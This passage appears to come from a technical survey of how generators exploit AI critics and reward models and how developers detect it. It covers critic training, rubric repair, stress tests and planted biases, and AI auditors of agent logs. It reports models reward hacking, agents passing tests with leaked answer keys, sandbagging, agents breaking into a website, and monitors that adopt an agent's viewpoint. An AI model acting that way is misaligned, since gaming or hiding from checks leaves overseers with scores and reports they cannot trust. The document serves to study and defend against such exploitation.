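A developer can try to correct the critic instead of restricting the generator. One way is to train a model specifically to criticize. This requires a way to tell good critiques from bad ones, and if that is a score, the critic can learn to exploit it too.

### Learning to criticize from people

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained OpenAI's models as critics by having them imitate critiques that people had written of short summaries. For example, one summary said that a story took place in a medieval kingdom, and the critique pointed out that the kingdom was in a video game. People who could see the model's critiques found about 50 per cent more flaws than people working alone.

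A critic trained by imitation has no score to exploit, but it also gets no reward for pointing out flaws that people tend to miss. Saunders and colleagues compared models' critiques of summaries with the same models' yes-or-no judgments of whether a summary had a flaw. The critiques lagged behind the judgments, and the gap showed no clear sign of closing as the models grew, so even large models probably left relevant knowledge out of their critiques. The models had to produce a critique even when the summary was perfect, though a developer could use the yes-or-no judgment to decide whether to ask for one.

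OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train CriticGPT, a critic for computer code (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). Contractors added subtle bugs to code written by ChatGPT and explained each one as if they had found it in a review. OpenAI asked them to check that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. They then rated several critiques of the altered code. OpenAI trained a reward model to predict these ratings, and trained CriticGPT to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

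A rater who knows where the bug is can easily tell whether a critique found it. An obscure complaint about another line is much harder to check, so the reward does less to discourage invented problems. CriticGPT caught more of the planted bugs than paid reviewers did, and on code with natural errors, raters preferred model-written critiques to human ones in 63 per cent of cases. But it also reported bugs that didn't exist. Longer critiques found more real bugs and contained more invented ones and more trivial complaints.

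McAleese and colleagues made this trade-off adjustable. For each piece of code, a search tries 28 samples and keeps the critique with the highest value of

reward model's score + λ × number of passages criticized.

Suppose a critique with two comments scores 5 and one with six comments scores 4. The search picks the two-comment critique at λ = 0. At λ = 0.5 it picks the six-comment critique, whose total is 7 against 6 for the other. The standard setting gave about four comments per critique.

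The best setting depends on who reads the critique. Contractors often deleted CriticGPT's comments, and teams of contractors and CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone while reporting fewer invented ones. In an automatic loop, nobody deletes the invented bugs, so an attempt to fix one may break the program. Most of the training code contained a planted bug, which may have taught the critic to expect one.

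### Rewarding the critique, the revision, or both

In a loop, a critique is only useful if it leads to a better revision. Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, compared three rewards for training a critic of creative writing and research reports. In each case the critic, Qwen3-8B, wrote four critiques of the same draft, and the generator, also Qwen3-8B, revised the draft once for each. A judge scored the results, and GRPO made the better-scoring critiques more likely. With x as the task, y₀ as the draft, c as the critique and y₁ as the revision, the rewards were:

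| What the reward measures | Formula | What the judge reads |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the critique | (s₁ + s₂ + … + s₆) / 6, with each s from 1 to 10 | x, y₀, c |
| Improvement | 1 if y₁ is better than y₀, 0.5 if equal, 0 if worse | x, y₀, y₁ |
| Both | T(x, y₀, c, y₁), from 1 to 10 | x, y₀, c, y₁ |

The six marks in the first formula are for qualities such as specificity and focus on the most important problems. For the combined score T, which Kim and colleagues call TAISCORE, the judge first rates whether the critique is valid, whether the generator followed it, whether the targeted weakness improved, and whether everything still fits the task. The judge then gives an overall score without using fixed weights.

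Rewarding a critic only for the quality of its critiques can favour advice that the generator can't carry out. For a martial-arts story, a larger critic recommended a coordinated redesign of the symbolism, the characters' motives, the climax and the dialogue, while a smaller critic recommended local changes such as adding a rival. The judge gave the larger critic's critique 9.00 out of 10 and the smaller critic's 8.33. But the judge gave the generator only 3.50 for following the larger critic's advice, compared with 8.75 for following the smaller critic's.

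Rewarding a critique only for improvement can give it credit for gains the revision would have made without it. The table shows scores on WritingBench, a writing test marked by a model. The first drafts averaged 72.33. The last column gives scores for new first drafts, written after Kim and colleagues trained the generator to prefer its successful revisions to the original drafts.

| Source of the critique | Revised drafts | First drafts after training |
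|---|---|---|
| No critique, just a request to improve | 73.30 | – |
| Untrained critic with 120 billion parameters | 73.82 | 75.41 |
| Critic rewarded for quality | 74.23 | 75.18 |
| Critic rewarded for improvement | 74.44 | 75.63 |
| Critic rewarded for both | 75.11 | 75.96 |
| Same, with critic and generator trained in turns | – | 76.72 |

When Kim and colleagues gave the generator critiques written for other drafts, the revisions averaged only 72.88, so the content of the matching critiques mattered.

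The combined reward did best, perhaps partly because it is finer-grained. If all four revisions beat the draft, the improvement reward gives each a 1, so the critic learns nothing from comparing them, whereas their combined scores can still differ. Scoring improvement on a ten-point scale would test this explanation.

The combined reward can also be exploited, because it could train the critic to request whatever the judge overrates. Suppose the judge overrates the stock sentence about the "broader operational context". If the critic asks for that sentence, the generator can add it exactly as requested, and the revision then appears to the judge to fix a weakness and improve the text. The improvement reward has the same problem.

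The same fixed judge, gpt-oss-120b, supplied all three rewards and selected the revisions used to train the generator. Kim and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 rescore 800 revisions, and the two judges agreed on 77.9 per cent of the pairs that neither scored as a tie. But an untrained critic wrote the critiques for those revisions, so this check doesn't show whether the judges would still agree after training had pushed the critic towards gpt-oss-120b's preferences.

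Human readers provide better evidence of the improvement than the model judge does. Three students compared answers to 50 writing tasks without knowing which system wrote them. By majority vote, they preferred answers from the generator trained with the combined-reward critic on 42 tasks and answers from the original generator on 3. They also preferred answers from training in turns to answers from training the critic once, by 36 to 5. The students didn't compare the three rewards with one another, so the ranking of the rewards still depends on models.

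### Tying the critic's reasons to people's

Many critics compare two answers, explain their reasoning and name the better one. Developers usually train them on whether the verdict matches a person's. With only two possible verdicts, a critic can often be right for a bad reason. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a critic called two answers about the French Revolution factually correct and chose the better-organized one. The human reviewer chose the same answer, but because the other one contained historical errors.

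Wang and colleagues estimate that 26 per cent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts and 34 per cent of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's came with flawed critiques. They counted a critique as flawed if its main points differed too much from the human reviewer's. This standard is probably too strict, since two people can have different good reasons for the same choice.

Their remedy rewards the critic for similar reasons as well as the right verdict:

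R = 1 + λ if the verdict is right and the reasons are similar enough, 1 if only the verdict is right, and 0 if the verdict is wrong.

A model measures how similar the critique's main points are to a person's. This is easier for the model than judging directly whether the critique is right. On 49 hand-labelled critiques, GPT-5 mini classified 24 correctly when it judged them directly and 42 when it compared their main points with a person's.

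The critic exploited this reward too. Wang and colleagues first measured similarity by recall, the share of the person's points that the critique mentioned, and the critic learned to list too many points. They switched to F1, which also depends on how many of the critic's points the person had made. In longer runs, the critic then repeated identical points and its verdicts got worse, so they told the model making the comparison to check for repetition.

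Most training data has no human critiques, so Wang and colleagues trained another model to predict the similarity reward. When they froze this model, its accuracy fell as the critic changed, but when they kept updating it on the human critiques, it stayed accurate. With a 7-billion-parameter critic, adding the reward for reasons raised average accuracy on seven tests from 61.6 to 63.4 per cent. (They report 64.8, but the seven scores they list average 63.4.)

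Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, use human critiques to learn what a good critique should cover. One model writes a list of key points for each pair of answers, and another marks each point as matched, missing or misstated in the critique. If m, u and e are the numbers of points with each mark, the score is

q = 2m / (2m + u + 2e),

and the critic's reward is 1 + λq for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. A critique that matches three of four points and misses the fourth scores 6/7, or 0.86. If it misstates the fourth point, it scores only 0.75.

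The formula ignores anything outside the list, so adding ten invented complaints would leave the score at 0.86. This seems to encourage the listing trick that Wang and colleagues saw. But Li and colleagues found that their critic's critiques were about as long as those from other methods, so the critic doesn't seem to have done this on a large scale.

Only 12,000 of their 60,000 training examples came with human critiques. With Gemma 3 12B as the critic, the full method averaged 70.3 per cent accuracy on seven tests, compared with 67.4 per cent when they rewarded only the verdict. Removing q from the reward raised the share of right verdicts with unreliable reasons from 17.1 to 25.8 per cent. Freezing the model that writes the key points lowered average accuracy to 66.7 per cent, slightly worse than rewarding only the verdict. As in Wang and colleagues' experiment, a fixed model for judging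 critiques became a poor guide during training.

People contributed to this process only at the start, by writing critiques. Qwen3.7-Max turned those critiques into the original key points, and GPT-5.5 measured the quality of the finished critiques. Any mistake these models share with the critic could go undetected in both steps.

### Six attempts to recalibrate a judge

Rewriting a judge's instructions takes fewer resources than training it. Wahi tried this on the code-quality judge from his field study and compared its scores with reference scores for 54 code directories. The table shows how often the two sets of scores matched exactly.

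| Round | Change to the judge's prompt | Exact matches | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 25 (46.3%) | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions of the scores | 24 (44.4%) | 0.69 |
| 3 | Limits on scores for code with memory leaks | 25 (46.3%) | 0.69 |
| 4 | Steps for checking the reasoning | 24 (44.4%) | 0.65 |
| 5 | Limits for another kind of leak | 23 (42.6%) | 0.72 |
| 6 | Reasons before the score | 28 (51.9%) | 0.57 |

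Four rounds of changes to the wording did not improve exact agreement. In the last round, Wahi kept the same rubric and changed only the output format, so that the judge wrote its reasons before its score. A model writes its output in order, so a score that comes first can't benefit from the explanation that follows.

The last change added five matches over the previous round but only three over the original prompt. The average error also fell, so an improvement is plausible, but its size is uncertain because these are single runs. Better agreement on a fixed set of programs also doesn't make a judge safe to optimize against, as Liu and colleagues found with their reasoning judges.

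The new wording may not have helped because some of the judge's mistakes were about what counts as good code. The judge gave one library 4 out of 5 and praised its error handling as defensive, although the library contained real passwords and silently discarded every error. Telling the judge to read more carefully would probably have changed nothing, because it had described the relevant code and treated a serious fault as a strength.

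Wahi had tuned the judge on 15 directories, and it matched the reference scores on 12 of them, or 80 per cent. With the same prompt, it matched 51.9 per cent across all 54. If the 15 were part of the 54, it matched only 16 of the remaining 39, or 41 per cent. Wahi attributes the drop to overfitting, but the labels may also have contributed. Engineers had scored only 15 directories, apparently the same ones, and a model calibrated on their scores had labelled the other 39. A judge that agreed perfectly with the engineers would still have disagreed with some of that model's scores. Most of the evidence in the table therefore measures how well one model agrees with another.

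### Searching for mistakes and repairing them

Another approach is to look for answers that fool the critic and correct the critic before the generator finds them. CriticGPT's contractors did some of this by hand when they planted bugs that an earlier critic missed. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) describes REFORM, a method that automates the search for answers that fool a reward model.

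REFORM uses one model trained to write good answers and another trained to write bad ones. As the first model writes, REFORM picks from its most likely next tokens those that lower the reward model's score while keeping the text fluent, which should produce a good answer with a low score. With the second model, it picks tokens that raise the score, to produce bad answers with high scores. It then adds the answers that the reward model ranks wrongly to the training data, with corrected labels, and retrains the reward model.

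Searching from only 5 per cent of the original examples made the new reward model less sensitive, on average, to padding, repetition, misspellings and capital letters, although its sensitivity to capital letters alone rose slightly. Its accuracy on ordinary answers fell from 63.3 to 62.7 per cent on one dataset (three answers out of 512) and from 68.8 to 67.0 per cent on another (nine out of 512). These drops are small, but they show that a repair can make other judgments worse.

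The corrected labels can also be wrong. REFORM assumes that an answer is bad because it came from a model trained to write bad answers, and Pathmanathan and Huang used these answers without having people label them. If an answer is actually good, training on the wrong label teaches the reward model a new mistake.

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) repairs the rubric instead. Its method, RubricArmor, starts with a model-written rubric and looks for bad answers that meet every criterion. For instance, a rubric for a question about the capital of France might check only that the answer names Paris. An answer that places Paris in Asia would then get full marks, so the repaired rubric also checks the location.

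Each round has an attack and a repair. The attack succeeds if the answer gets full marks and a separate quality judge confirms that it has a serious defect. Another model then revises the rubric, and the program accepts the revision only if

- the bad answer no longer gets full marks, and
- a reviewing model agrees that the new rubric detects the defect and keeps the other valid criteria.

The process runs for up to seven rounds. Yang and colleagues tested the rubrics on nine sets of answer pairs in which the better answer was known. On average, the original rubrics identified the better answer 70.1 per cent of the time, the repaired ones 77.1 per cent, and those from the best competing method 74.0 per cent. The number of criteria hardly grew, from 4.36 to 4.66 per rubric on one benchmark, so the gain came mostly from better criteria.

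It was important for the attacker to write out the bad answer. When it only described possible defects, average accuracy was 71.7 per cent, and accuracy on difficult chat questions fell to 69.1 per cent, from 74.7 per cent with the original rubrics. Yang and colleagues suggest that repairs for unconfirmed defects can penalize valid answers. Critics are known to imagine faults when asked to find them, and here the imagined faults end up in the rubric.

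### Whether repair removes errors or moves them

Several results suggest that one form of exploitation can replace another. Wang and colleagues' critic went from long lists to repetition, and when Lyu and colleagues made a judge reject one exploit, another took over within 20 steps. But a repair that creates a new error can still be worthwhile if the generator rarely exploits that error.

Lyu and colleagues' exposure formula shows how. Suppose a generator writes 256 reports per training step and uses two bad phrases, A in 2 per cent of them and B in 0.5 per cent. These invented figures show how often the critic accepts each phrase, and how many undeserved rewards result:

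| | A accepted | B accepted | Undeserved rewards per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 60% | 10% | 3.2 |
| After repair | 5% | 60% | 1.0 |

The repair moved the critic's error from A to B and cut undeserved rewards by about two thirds. Exploitation should start later, but B could still take over in a long run, because the critic now accepts it as often as it used to accept A.

RubricArmor's gains level off after several rounds, which Yang and colleagues take as a sign that the rubrics have become robust, but the attacker may also be unable to find the weaknesses that remain. The same underlying model writes the attacks, confirms the defects and repairs the rubric, so a defect that this model can't detect will survive every round. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that errors by the quality judge can get into the rubric. Attacking the finished rubrics with a different model, and having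 people confirm the defects, would help show whether few weaknesses remain or the original attacker can't find them.

Training a generator on the repaired rubrics partly tests them, because the generator can find weaknesses that the repairs missed. Across three generators and five measures, RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of 15 cases, and its lead held when the evaluation corrected for length and formatting. For the smallest generator, the length-corrected win rate rose from 15.6 to 24.3 per cent, compared with 22.8 for the best competing method. GPT-4.1 judged these results, and GPT-4.1 mini, a smaller model from the same family, applied the rubrics during training. The repaired rubrics were probably harder to exploit in ways GPT-4.1 can detect, but if a generator exploited a weakness that both models share, the evaluation would have counted that as an improvement.

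## How to tell whether a loop is exploiting its critic

When a critic's score rises from 6 to 8, a developer wants to know how much of the rise reflects better output. Machine learning developers usually check this by testing on new cases. With the delivery reports, testing on new quarters would expose a habit of blaming strikes, but it would not expose the stock sentence about the "broader operational context", because the same critic would still overrate it.

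In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on medical questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, they tested it on HealthBench-Hard, a set of 1,000 prompts from outside the training data. Both GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge from another company, graded the answers. The score from Sonnet peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and then fell, while the score from GPT-4o-mini kept rising to 72 per cent. Although the questions and rubrics were both new, GPT-4o-mini's scores alone would have shown another 360 steps of apparent improvement.

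The gap between the two judges' scores grew from 29 to 44 points. Yang and colleagues did not interpret the size of this gap, since GPT-4o-mini may give higher scores in general. But a constant difference in scoring can't explain why one score fell while the other rose. That pattern could still arise if a judge's errors changed as the answers changed, so the researchers also examined the answers, which had become more like templates.

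Wahi uses a warning that compares two sets of cases instead of two judges, and goes off when the pass rate rises on the training cases but not on held-out ones. This is a sensible way to detect overfitting to examples, but it probably would not have gone off when the compliance prompt picked up its judge's vocabulary, because the same judge would have favored the preamble on both sets. Detecting critic exploitation requires changing the evaluator as well as the cases.

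### Splitting the gap into parts

Comparing scores from several evaluators can show where the gap comes from. In an invented example, a loop has revised a batch of delivery reports, and four kinds of evaluator grade the final drafts. Each kind had given the first drafts an average score of 6.0.

| Evaluator | Final drafts | Drop from the row above | What the drop measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| The loop's critic, with its history | 8.0 | | |
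| A fresh copy of the same critic | 7.3 | 0.7 | Score drift |
| A judge from another model family | 6.7 | 0.6 | Errors particular to this critic |
| People | 6.2 | 0.5 | Errors that AI judges share |

The gap between the loop's critic and the people is 1.8 points, and the three drops add up to it:

S_loop − Q = (S_loop − S_fresh) + (S_fresh − S_other) + (S_other − Q).

If the evaluators start from different scores, the formula should use the change in each one's score since the first round. If a strict judge's score goes from 5.0 to 5.7 and a more lenient judge's goes from 6.0 to 6.7, both have risen by 0.7.

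In this example the reports improved by 0.2 points, not 2. Clearing the critic's history would remove 0.7 points of the 1.8-point gap. The other 1.1 points come from errors that a fresh copy of the critic also makes, and replacing the critic with the other judge would remove only about half of those.

Existing studies cover parts of this table. Pan and colleagues compared the loop's judge, a fresh copy of that judge and human readers, but did not include a judge from another model family. In the medical run, GPT-4o-mini graded each answer without a history, so there was no drift to measure. The 15-point increase in the gap therefore belongs to the middle term.

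### What the split assumes

The calculation assumes that a one-point difference means the same for every evaluator and everywhere on the scale. Some judges give almost everything a 6 or a 7. If the judge from the other family does this, its scores will barely rise even when the reports really improve, and the middle term will look too large. Having all the evaluators grade a set of reports ranging from terrible to excellent before the loop starts would reveal the problem.

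The drafts must also not be chosen for their high scores, because some will have scored high by chance, and a fresh copy would give those lower scores even without any drift. It is safer to grade each report's last draft, whatever it scored, and to average several scores from the fresh copy.

Human marks are only an estimate of Q, because people make mistakes too. The essay readers, for example, couldn't know that GPT-4 had invented the best friend called Lisa. If people overrate the final reports by half a point, true quality is 5.7, and the errors behind the last term are twice as large as they look.

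The least reliable part of this method is the judge from the other family. If it shares some of the critic's quirks, part of what belongs in the middle term moves to the last one. If it misses real improvements, part of what belongs in the last term moves to the middle one. Neither mistake affects the total of 1.8, because the formula adds this judge's score once and subtracts it once. Even strong judges make many errors. The three in Mahmoud and colleagues' panel scored about 80 out of 100 for agreement with human graders (macro-F1, which weighs both kinds of verdict equally), which is roughly the level of agreement between human graders. Small experiments in *held out monitors sometimes degrade even when not trained* suggest that an evaluator can also become less accurate during a run that never used its scores.

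One way to reduce shared errors is to ask the judge a different question. Robertson and Koyejo (2025), in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, don't ask a model which of two texts is better. They ask whether both come from the same source. For delivery reports, the judge would see two reports and decide whether they describe the same quarter. The score is

share of true pairs recognized + share of false pairs recognized − 1,

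so a judge that recognizes 90 per cent of the true pairs and 80 per cent of the false ones gives 0.7, while guessing gives 0. Rewriting a report without going back to the records can't add information about the quarter, so polish alone shouldn't help. When Robertson and Koyejo altered texts to fool the evaluators, this method still told faithful texts from problematic ones with an AUC of 0.70 to 0.77, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ordinary judges fell to between 0.54 and 0.67.

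The method measures how much information a text preserves, which is only part of quality. A report can contain every relevant date and still draw the wrong conclusion. Two reports can also share useless details, and Robertson and Koyejo acknowledge that deliberately adding such details could defeat the measure.

None of these comparisons shows what caused the gap. Perhaps any revision makes a report smoother, and AI judges overrate smooth reports. The gap would then grow even if the generator never received the critic's comments. Finding the cause requires an experiment that changes something in the loop.

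### Swapping the critic

The developer can change the critic halfway through the loop. Suppose critic A guides the first five rounds and critic B, from another model family, guides the next five. A lower score right after the swap means little, because B may be stricter, so B should also score the first drafts. If A's scores for the drafts written after the swap fall while B's scores and human scores rise, the loop is undoing changes that raised only A's scores.

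Two further runs make this easier to interpret. One starts with B, to show whether the effect depends on the order. The other replaces A with a fresh copy of A, which clears the history and changes nothing else, so whatever happens afterward is not due to a difference in taste.

The test can miss exploitation in two ways. If B's critiques also praise the stock sentence, the generator keeps it. If they neither praise nor fault it, the generator may still leave it in. In later rounds, the loop can also learn to exploit B's weaknesses, so the rounds just after a swap are the most informative.

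### False and irrelevant critiques

Another test keeps the critic but replaces the critique it wrote for each draft. Kim and colleagues gave the generator critiques written for other drafts, and they also tried one generic critique for every draft. The critiques from other drafts came from the same critic and had the same style, but their advice didn't fit. Scores were higher when the generator received the critique written for its own draft.

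These scores don't show that the critiques gave good advice. A model awarded the scores, and a critique that correctly identifies what that model overrates would also beat a misplaced one. The comparison needs human scores as well.

Misplaced critiques, those attached to the wrong report, are a flawed control when the critic makes the same request every time. If it always asks for more context, the control group picks up the stock sentence too, and subtracting that group's results hides the exploitation. A generic request to improve the report avoids this.

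For a stronger test, the developer gives the generator a false critique of a correct passage, for instance that the delays began in January when the records show February. If the generator changes the date and a fresh copy of the critic raises its score, the critic is rewarding something other than accuracy. This resembles Melcer and colleagues' test with wrong labels, except that the false information is about one particular draft.

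The generator may also ignore the critique. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (2026) cites earlier work in which models kept their wrong answers despite targeted critiques written with access to the right answer. If a false critique does no damage, the critic may be sound, or the generator may not have followed the advice. The developer should therefore record how often the generator follows the critiques it receives.

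A model's second attempt may succeed even if the content of the feedback didn't help, because the prompt is longer, its format has changed, it tells the model to retry, or the model simply gets another try. To control for these explanations, *Falsification, Not Exposure* (2026), a study of small models repairing code, compares real feedback with placebos that imitate its form and gives every condition the same number of attempts. It attributes the benefit of real feedback to facts obtained by running the code.

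### Changing the style and keeping the content

Li and colleagues found that rewording a scientific paper without changing its content raised an AI reviewer's score. The same procedure can be used to test a critic. An editor changes the headings, length or tone of a text while preserving what it says, and the critic grades both versions. A critic that responds to content should give them about the same score. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025, revised January 2026) calls this kind of check an evaluator stress test.

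A critic can fail this test without any loop having exploited it. To connect the two, one also needs to know how much more often the suspicious feature appears after revision:

contribution to the gap = increase in the feature's frequency × undeserved points per use.

Suppose the stock sentence appears in 5 per cent of first drafts and 65 per cent of final ones, and that deleting it lowers the critic's score by 1 point but leaves the human marks unchanged. The sentence would then account for (0.65 − 0.05) × 1 = 0.6 points, which is the whole middle term in the example. If the sentence were already in 65 per cent of first drafts, the critic would be just as biased, but the sentence would explain none of the growth.

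The developer has to guess which feature to change, and a stress test of style won't detect an invented fact. Style and content are also hard to separate. Putting the delivery times in a table changes only the format, but it may help the manager find the week when the delays began, in which case the critic should reward it. People therefore need to grade both versions too. There is little experience with such tests on critique loops. According to *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Shihab and colleagues' work covers models trained directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and systems other than language models.

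### Planting a bias and timing its discovery

With a natural bias, nobody knows what the loop will find or when. CHERRL, the test environment described in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, removes this uncertainty by adding a known bias to the reward:

reward = ordinary judge's score + 0.5 × b.

The ordinary score runs from 0 to 1, and b is 1 if a second judge finds the planted feature in the answer and 0 otherwise. The program records the two parts separately, so the researchers can track each through training.

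The researchers trained Qwen3-4B in eight settings, combining each of four biases with each of two task sets, HealthBench and VerInstruct. VerInstruct tests whether a model follows instructions. They dated the start of exploitation to the first step at which both the average bonus and the share of top-scoring answers with the planted feature were high. To define "high", they tried 12 pairs of thresholds and used the most common result.

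| Task | Planted preference | Exploitation began at step | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Blessings and friendly closings | 68 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 91 | 0.91 |
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 116 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | A fixed format | 301 | 0.86 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |
| HealthBench | A fixed format | Never | – |
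| VerInstruct | Blessings and friendly closings | Never | – |

The odds ratio compares how common the feature was in successful and unsuccessful answers during the first 60 steps. A value below 1 means that it was more common in unsuccessful answers. The model picked up such features later in training, presumably because rewarding good answers also discouraged their use. The odds ratio adds information to the exposure rule, which doesn't account for what else answers containing a pattern tend to get right.

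In this experiment, the gap between the reward and the ordinary score is by construction half the share of answers that earned the bonus, so it shows how far the habit has spread, not how much damage it did. Separate tests measured the damage. On HealthBench, the untrained model scored 42.8, the model trained without a planted bias scored 47.4, and the one trained with the self-praise bias scored 36.1. Arena-Hard, a general benchmark with an AI judge, could have been misleading. Of the models trained on VerInstruct, the one with the self-praise bias scored higher on Arena-Hard than the one without it (10.5 against 8.5), although it was much worse at following instructions (23.7 against 33.3 on the test IFBench).

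Planting a bias lets a developer test whether a loop could find a weakness of that kind in the time available, but it doesn't reveal the critic's natural weaknesses. The same model supplied the ordinary score and detected the bonus, so any mistake in the ordinary score goes unnoticed. Two of the researchers checked a sample of ordinary scores by hand, and their own marks differed by an average of 0.095. In the two settings without exploitation, the reward was certainly flawed but training didn't find the flaw, so a lack of exploitation doesn't show that a reward is sound.

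Five of the researchers also labelled 120 answers by how visible the planted habit was, without knowing which stage of training each came from. All five agreed on 85 answers, and nearly all the disagreements were between neighbouring labels. People can evidently recognize such a habit consistently once they know what to look for, but spotting an unknown habit is harder.

### Test cases that nobody can honestly pass

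In one of Wahi's systems, agents found the answer keys in files left on the machine and passed every test, though their real ability was about 68 per cent. Wahi proposes planting test cases that no honest system can pass, so that a perfect score is evidence of cheating.

For the delivery reports, the developer might delete the records that explain the delays and enter a made-up cause in the answer key, such as a flood at a depot that doesn't exist. An honest report would say that the cause is unclear. If a report gives the flood as the cause, the system almost certainly got it from the key. The false cause should be too odd to guess, because a system that always attributes delays to the weather will sometimes match a more ordinary answer by chance.

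This catches stolen answers, but a generator can exploit a critic without stealing any. In a variant for critics, the critic has no answer key but still has a rubric that gives 5 points for identifying the cause. Since the records don't contain the cause, no draft deserves those points. If the critic awards them to 10 per cent of first drafts and 60 per cent of final ones, the generator has become better at convincing the critic that it has identified the cause.

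Such cases have to stay out of the loop. If they counted towards the score, the loop would reward a generator for making up causes and penalize one that admitted ignorance. They also detect only fairly crude exploitation. A generator could put the stock sentence in every report, admit that it doesn't know the cause, and still pass as honest.

### Letting AI read the logs

The logs of a long run contain far more text than people can read, so developers increasingly ask models to look for cheating in them. In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) tested several models, including GPT-6 Astra and Opus 4.8, on AI agents' logs that people had already labelled. Catching more cheating meant flagging more innocent logs by mistake. When allowed to flag 5 per cent of the innocent logs, the best models caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80 per cent of the sandbagging,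 in which an agent hides what it can do.

Five per cent sounds low, but most logs are innocent. Suppose 20 of 1,000 logs contain reward hacking and the auditor catches 19 of them. It also flags 49 of the 980 innocent ones, so only 19 of its 68 flags, or 28 per cent, are correct. Someone has to check every flag before acting on it. The total is still useful for estimating how common the problem is:

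estimated share = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate).

Here that gives (0.068 − 0.05) / (0.95 − 0.05) = 0.02, which is correct. Hall and Thompson likewise conclude that AI auditors are better suited to measuring how often misbehaviour happens than to catching every case. But the estimate is very sensitive to the false-alarm rate. If the false-alarm rate on these logs were actually 6 per cent and the developer assumed 5, the estimate would be about 3 per cent instead of 2.

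An auditor can also be persuaded by what it reads. Hall and Thompson quote warnings from METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. METR used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse about 1,300 transcripts of agents that had broken into the website Hugging Face, and found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. In a critique loop, the auditor reads plausible comments followed by revisions that follow them, and it may conclude that nothing is wrong.

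CHERRL describes an auditor that compares answers from different stages of training instead of judging them one at a time. It sees the tasks, the answers and the total reward, but not the separate bonus. It samples early and late answers, forms a hypothesis about what has changed, and then narrows down when the change began. On the six runs with exploitation, its estimates were off by 20 steps on average, at about five cents per run. A simpler monitor that read a few answers from each of 16 steps, without tools or memory, missed three of the six, probably because a habit like a friendly closing looks suspicious only once it appears in nearly every answer.

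The auditor's explanations were less reliable than its dates. For the run with friendly closings, it gave padding with comments about the answer as the cause, and a second version gave length. The researchers also tested it only on runs where exploitation had occurred, so its false-alarm rate is unknown. An auditor that raised an alarm on every run would have missed nothing in that test. The researchers could have started measuring the false-alarm rate on the two runs without exploitation.

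AI auditors may be better at ranking logs than at classifying them. *Incident-Arena* (2026), a project on the reliability of AI agents, had several models grade logs for reward hacking. The models agreed more on how the logs ranked by suspiciousness than on which category each belonged in, though *Incident-Arena* notes that models can agree and all be wrong. A developer could have people read the most suspicious logs first and decide which ones count as reward hacking.

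### An experiment on a critique loop

These methods can be combined in one experiment on written reports. It would need 300 sets of delivery records, each with a cause that experts have established. In half of them the cause should be hard to find, since Lyu and colleagues saw exploitation only on hard problems. A generator writes one first draft per set, and each draft then goes through five rounds of revision in each of five arms:

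| Arm | What the generator receives | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Full loop | The critic's comments and score | The loop under test |
| Score only | The critic's score | Shows what the comments add |
| Misplaced comments | The critic's comments on another report | Separates the critic's general tastes from its specific advice |
| No critic | A request to improve the report | Shows what revision does by itself |
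| Planted flaw | Comments and score from a critic told to add 2 points for the stock sentence | Shows whether the experiment can detect exploitation |

The critic sees only the current draft, so the draft's history can't affect its score. Each loop is judged on its last draft, even if an earlier one scored higher, so that lucky scores don't add to the gap. All arms use the same generator, number of rounds and length limit.

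With the first drafts, this makes six versions of each report. Eighteen raters with logistics experience grade them against the critic's rubric, and three raters grade each version. Each rater reads one version of every report, 50 from each arm and 50 first drafts, in random order. Raters see the records and the established cause, so they can catch invented facts, but they don't see the arm, the round or the critic's score. At ten minutes per report, each rater spends 50 hours grading, and together they produce 5,400 ratings.

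The main result compares the full loop with revision without a critic:

E = (S_full − S_none) − (Q_full − Q_none).

S is the average of five scores from fresh copies of the critic, and Q is the average of the three human marks. Both arms start from the same draft, so the draft's score cancels out. E is the extra score the loop gained from its critic without a matching gain in quality.

The decision rule has to be public before the first run. *Falsification, Not Exposure* likewise fixed in advance what an unfavourable result would mean. Lyu and colleagues recorded their predictions before training and defined exploitation as a rise of at least 5 percentage points, seen in two evaluations in a row. For the delivery reports, a reasonable limit is a quarter of a point on the ten-point scale:

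- If the whole 95 per cent confidence interval for E is above 0.25, the loop exploited its critic.
- If the whole interval is below 0.25, this counts against exploitation of any practical importance.
- If the interval includes 0.25, the question stays open.

This rule determines how many reports the experiment needs. Suppose E varies between reports with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. With 300 reports, the standard error is 1.5/√300, or about 0.09, and the interval extends 0.17 points either side of the estimate. The experiment then has about an 82 per cent chance of detecting exploitation if E is 0.5, and the same chance of ruling it out if E is 0. The 1.5 is a guess and should be checked in a pilot with 30 other reports. If the standard deviation is 2, the experiment needs about 530 reports for the same chances.

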